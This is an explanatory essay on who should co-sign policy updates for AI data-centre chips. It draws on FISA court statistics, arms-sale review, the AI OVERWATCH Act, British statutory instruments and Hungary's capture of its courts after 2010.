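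Supporters of judicial signers could use *Mistretta* to defend a chip commission that included judges. Opponents would reply that judges have long experience of sentencing but none of setting computing limits. The president could also remove members of the sentencing commission for cause, although the judges among them would have kept their seats on the bench. A judge on a similar chip commission could likewise lose the key while remaining a judge.

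Requiring a judge's approval is easier to defend legally if the judge's question resembles the one in a warrant application. If an agency wanted to refuse a licence to a particular data centre, for example, a judge could hear the owner, decide whether the evidence met the statutory standard, and sign or decline to sign the refusal. This is much closer to ordinary judicial work than deciding whether a new rule for every chip is wise. The same is true of the earlier proposal to let two judges license a newspaper's chips directly if the executive refused, since they would be settling a dispute between two parties.

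### How often judges refuse

American judges very rarely refuse wiretaps in ordinary criminal cases. From 2013 to 2015, federal and state judges reported authorizing 11,278 wiretaps and denying two.

Applications to monitor suspected spies and terrorists go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. From 1979 to 2012 it rejected 11 out of more than 33,900 surveillance applications. Later figures from the federal courts' administrative office give a fuller picture:

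| Year | Applications | Approved as proposed | Changed | Refused in part | Refused in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,752 | 1,378 (79%) | 339 (19%) | 26 (1.5%) | 9 (0.5%) |
| 2017 | 1,614 | 1,147 (71%) | 391 (24%) | 50 (3.1%) | 26 (1.6%) |
| 2018 | 1,318 | 985 (75%) | 261 (20%) | 42 (3.2%) | 30 (2.3%) |

The court seemed to become stricter in 2016 because the method of counting changed. The older figures counted only final applications, so the usual approval rate of more than 99% left out changes that the court required at the draft stage and proposals that the government withdrew when it learned that the court would refuse them. The newer figures include both. In 2013 the presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters it received over three months.

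Even a complete count would not show whether the judges were careful, because agencies choose what to submit. Suppose an agency has 100 possible applications, of which 20 are weak. If a lenient court refuses only a tenth of weak applications, the agency may submit all 100 and get 98 approved. If a strict court would refuse nearly all the weak ones, the agency may not submit them, and the court may approve all 80 that remain. The strict court has the higher approval rate, although it kept 20 weak applications from being approved and the lenient court stopped only two.

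For the same reason, a judge who signed every policy update for ten years might approve updates too easily or might have deterred all the bad ones. Sending signers a flawed test update, as suggested earlier, would better measure how carefully they review.

### Where the judge gets the facts

Two investigations by the Justice Department's inspector general did check applications that the court had approved. The first, in December 2019, concerned Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The FBI obtained permission to monitor Page in October 2016 and renewed it three times. The inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications. For example, the FBI did not tell the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US intelligence agency, a fact that would have made some of his dealings with Russians look less suspicious.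 An FBI lawyer later altered an email so that it denied the relationship, and pleaded guilty to doing so.

Four different judges approved the four applications, but they all relied on the same investigators, which made the safeguard weaker than it looks. The Justice Department later accepted that at least the last two applications had lacked a sufficient legal basis.

The inspector general then checked whether the Page case was unusual. The FBI is supposed to keep a file of documents supporting every factual statement in an application. In March 2020 the inspector general reported on a sample of 29 applications from eight field offices. The FBI could not find the file for four of them, and for three of those four it was unsure whether one had ever existed. The other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, averaging about 20 each, which the judges had no practical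 way of finding. Many were minor, such as a wrong date, and the Justice Department later judged that only a few were material and that none had made the surveillance unlawful.

A judge who signs policy updates would have one advantage over a surveillance judge, who can't interview an informant or search the FBI's records. With competent engineers, the signing judge could examine the code that the chips will run. The judge would still depend on the executive for the reasons behind the update. If an agency said that a foreign government was about to exploit a secret flaw, or that a laboratory was training a dangerous model, the engineers could confirm what the update did but not whether it was necessary.

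One remedy is to have a lawyer argue against the application. Since 2015, the surveillance court has been able to appoint outside experts to do this, mainly in cases that raise new legal questions. The Page applications raised questions of fact, and nobody argued the other side. A chip scheme could avoid the worst of this problem by telling owners about a proposed restriction before the judge signs it, because a data centre's owner, unlike a wiretap target, can't easily hide their activity within a few days.

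### Arms sales and the president's veto

Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the executive must notify Congress before approving a large arms sale, usually 30 days in advance. Congress can block the sale in that time by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval. Members have introduced about 300 of these resolutions, and none has stopped a sale, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026).

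The veto is the main reason. A joint resolution has the same force as a law, so it goes to the president, who has usually proposed the sale. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so a president can proceed with the support of only 34 senators or 146 representatives.

The original procedure was much stronger because it let simple majorities in the two houses block a sale without the president's agreement. *Chadha* made such legislative vetoes unconstitutional, and Congress replaced this one in 1986. That year 73 senators voted for a resolution to block a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed it and removed the most controversial missiles from the deal, after which 66 senators voted to override, one fewer than required. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United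 Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed them all, and the Senate did not come close to overriding him.

Congress has not blocked a sale in about 300 attempts, but that record is as ambiguous as a court's approval rate. Reagan's concession suggests that a resolution can change a sale without stopping it. Khawam argues that most of the real oversight happens earlier, in a confidential review that the State Department has offered since 1976. Committee staff get 20 to 40 days to ask questions, and committee leaders can place a "hold" on a sale. The department generally waits until it has settled their concerns. This lets the executive avoid a public fight and gives Congress some influence without a vote.

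The hold has no legal force, however. In February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a hold, and Congress could legally block them only by passing a joint resolution. Such a courtesy gives a second approver influence over an executive that wants to preserve good relations, but much less over a faction trying to capture a policy key, because that faction has already decided to ignore objections.

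### Thirty days to stop a chip licence

The AI Overwatch Act would apply the arms-sale procedure to licences to export advanced data-centre chips to China, Russia and several other countries.

In the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), the procedure works like this:

1. The Commerce Department sends two congressional committees a copy of the licence application, including the number of chips, the final user and any conditions.
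2. It certifies that the chips will not help the other country's armed forces or intelligence services, and supplies the analysis behind this conclusion.
3. The department must then wait at least 30 days before it issues the licence.
4. If Congress enacts a joint resolution against the export within those 30 days, the department may not issue it.

The resolution has to become law before the deadline, and a president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to veto it. Congress would therefore have to pass it within about two and a half weeks to leave any time for an override. The bill gives resolutions priority in both chambers, but an override would still need a two-thirds vote in each. Congress could pass an ordinary law after the deadline, though by then the chips might have left the country.

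The U.S. Senate's version of the Act, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), keeps the 30-day wait and extends the notice period to 60 days in summer, when Congress is often away. It has no joint-resolution clause, so Congress would have time to react but no special power to block a licence. It also bans licences for the most powerful chips. In June 2026 the bill's House sponsor, Brian Mast, offered the U.S. House *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which combined this ban with the joint-resolution clause but left out the priority procedure.

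Supporters have tried to overcome the veto by attaching the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's version included it. A president would have to veto the whole defence bill to stop the chip rules, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that the president may have to bargain.

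This tactic does not always work. In 2025 the White House and Nvidia persuaded Congress to drop an earlier chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that a spy scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had since strengthened support for export limits. On 4 December 2026, Faisal described a package that would ban sales of the most powerful chips to China for at least 18 months and keep the 30-day window for other advanced chips. The final text was due within days.

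Khawam doubts that the informal part of arms-sale review would develop for chips, because the Act is meant to restrain an administration that opposes its purpose. Without informal briefings beforehand, Congress would have to judge complicated transactions in 30 days. The notice would still bring decisions into the open and force the administration to defend them.

### When nobody acts

A bill that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi proposed in August 2025 would create a stronger check. It would block advanced chip exports to China unless the Commerce Department approved a shipment and Congress then passed a joint resolution allowing it. Congress.wiki, a site that summarizes legislation, lists a few exceptions, including humanitarian uses and US embassies. The other bill involves the same department and the same kind of resolution, but it lets exports proceed if Congress does nothing, while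 Krishnamoorthi's bill would block them.

| | Power to object (House version of the AI Overwatch Act) | Required consent (Krishnamoorthi's bill) |
|---|---|---|
| If Congress does nothing | The department may issue the licence after 30 days | The shipment stays illegal |
| Votes needed to stop an export the president wants | Two-thirds of both chambers | A majority against it in either chamber |
| What a distracted or divided Congress causes | Exports it might have opposed | The loss of exports it might have accepted |

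Legislatures are often distracted or divided, so many outcomes depend on what happens if they don't act. Under the AI Overwatch Act, a president can win by persuading party leaders to delay a vote, while under Krishnamoorthi's bill the same delay would defeat the president. A rule that requires a court or legislature to sign updates works like Krishnamoorthi's bill, because the chip rejects an update until the signature arrives.

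A power to object is also hard to build into a chip, because the chip's owner could keep the objection from reaching it. So somebody would have to issue a final signature after 30 days, confirming that nobody had objected. If an executive agency held the key for that signature, it could sign despite an objection, and the chip would accept the update.

Requiring consent can cause a lockout when the parties disagree, as US government shutdowns show. The Constitution forbids the government to spend money unless a law allows it, so an agency has to stop most of its work when its funding expires. In autumn 2025 a disagreement over spending closed much of the federal government for 43 days, and each side used the shutdown to demand concessions from the other. If chips had needed the same approval to keep running, the country's data centres would have been part of the bargaining. Krishnamoorthi's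 bill could cause a slower kind of lockout, because every shipment would need its own law and Congress usually passes only a few hundred laws in a two-year term.

Congress can pass a law for every decision, which is slow, or hold a power to object, which a determined president can usually defeat. *Chadha* makes it hard to find an option in between. A committee of 20 legislators could consider each update quickly, but American law does not let such a committee give or withhold binding consent.

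An expiry date offers a partial solution. Section 702, one of the government's main surveillance powers, expires unless Congress renews it, which it did in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Between renewals, the agencies did not need Congress's consent for each use. Congress could likewise authorize a set of chip rules for two years and require a new law to extend them. But by the time each Section 702 deadline arrived, the agencies depended on the power and could warn of disaster if it lapsed, so Congress argued about conditions and then renewed it.

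### When the government controls the legislature

In a parliamentary system, the government normally holds office because most members of the legislature support it, so the legislature's signature may add very little to the government's own. Britain has long experience of this with statutory instruments, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers Parliament has given them.

Many statutory instruments follow the "negative" procedure, under which they remain law unless either the House of Commons or the House of Lords votes against them, normally within 40 days. More important ones follow the "affirmative" procedure and need a vote of approval. Although only the second procedure requires consent, the results in the Commons have been almost the same. The Commons last refused an affirmative instrument in 1978, when the government had no majority, and it annulled no negative ones in the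 four decades after 1979. A government with a reliable majority can block objections and win approval votes.

Ministers sometimes drop a proposal because members of their own party threaten to rebel, so these figures understate the influence of the Commons. The House of Lords, where governments often lack a majority, is a more independent approver. In October 2015 it voted to delay cuts to tax credits, which are payments to people on low incomes. The government abandoned the cuts a month later. It also commissioned a review, which recommended taking away the Lords' power to reject instruments and letting them only ask the Commons to think again. Ministers eventually dropped the idea, but the episode shows that a government may respond to a second approver's refusal by considering limits on its powers.

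A parliamentary state that wants a legislative signer would therefore do better to give the key to the opposition than to the legislature as a whole. Britain does something similar for public spending, where by convention an opposition member chairs the committee that examines the government's accounts. The chair can publicize problems but cannot veto spending, and no British convention gives the opposition a power as strong as a policy key.

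### Hungary after 2010

Hungary shows how a governing party can take over several approvers in turn. In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally won about 53% of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats in the single-chamber parliament, which was enough to change the constitution.

- **July 2010:** parliament changed how it nominated judges to the Constitutional Court. Previously each party had one place on the nominating committee, so the government needed some opposition support. Now places depended on a party's share of seats. The same month, parliament chose a Fidesz legislator to run the state audit office for 12 years.
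- **Autumn 2010:** parliament filled all five seats on a new media council with Fidesz nominees, who had nine-year terms. The Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on severance payments, and parliament responded by removing most of the court's power to review tax and budget laws.
- **2011:** parliament adopted a new constitution with Fidesz's votes and enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, which let it appoint the additional members.
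- **2012:** a new law lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, forcing out roughly one in ten. A new office, headed by the wife of a leading Fidesz politician, gained wide powers over judicial appointments.
- **2013:** most members of the Constitutional Court were now judges whom Fidesz had chosen. A constitutional amendment cancelled the legal force of the court's decisions from before the new constitution.

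The government said voters had given it a mandate to complete the break with communism, and it generally followed the formal procedures for changing the law. In November 2012 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that the sudden change to the retirement age was unlawful discrimination. By then the government had filled many of the posts, and most of the judges did not return to their old jobs.

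Under Rule B, a party with this much power would have controlled the legislators and agency officials almost immediately. It would have needed about three years to gain a majority on the Constitutional Court, so judicial signers would have delayed capture but not prevented it. Staggered terms would not have helped much, because parliament created new seats and ended existing terms early.

In December 2024, Germany tried to guard against a similar sequence by writing the size of its Constitutional Court and the judges' 12-year terms into its constitution. It also allowed one legislative chamber to choose a judge if the other could not agree on one, which reduces the risk that a blocking minority will leave seats empty. These rules protect the court from a simple majority, but not from a party that can change the constitution, as Fidesz could.

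Chips could add an obstacle that Hungary's government did not face. If each judge had personally held a key under the tiered rules described earlier, the chips would have accepted new judicial signers only if at least two of the old ones signed. The government would have had to persuade or threaten the retired judges, seize their devices, or order the manufacturer to replace the chips' firmware. The government could also have blamed the judges for any lockout, and many voters might have agreed that retired officials should not be able to hold up an elected government.
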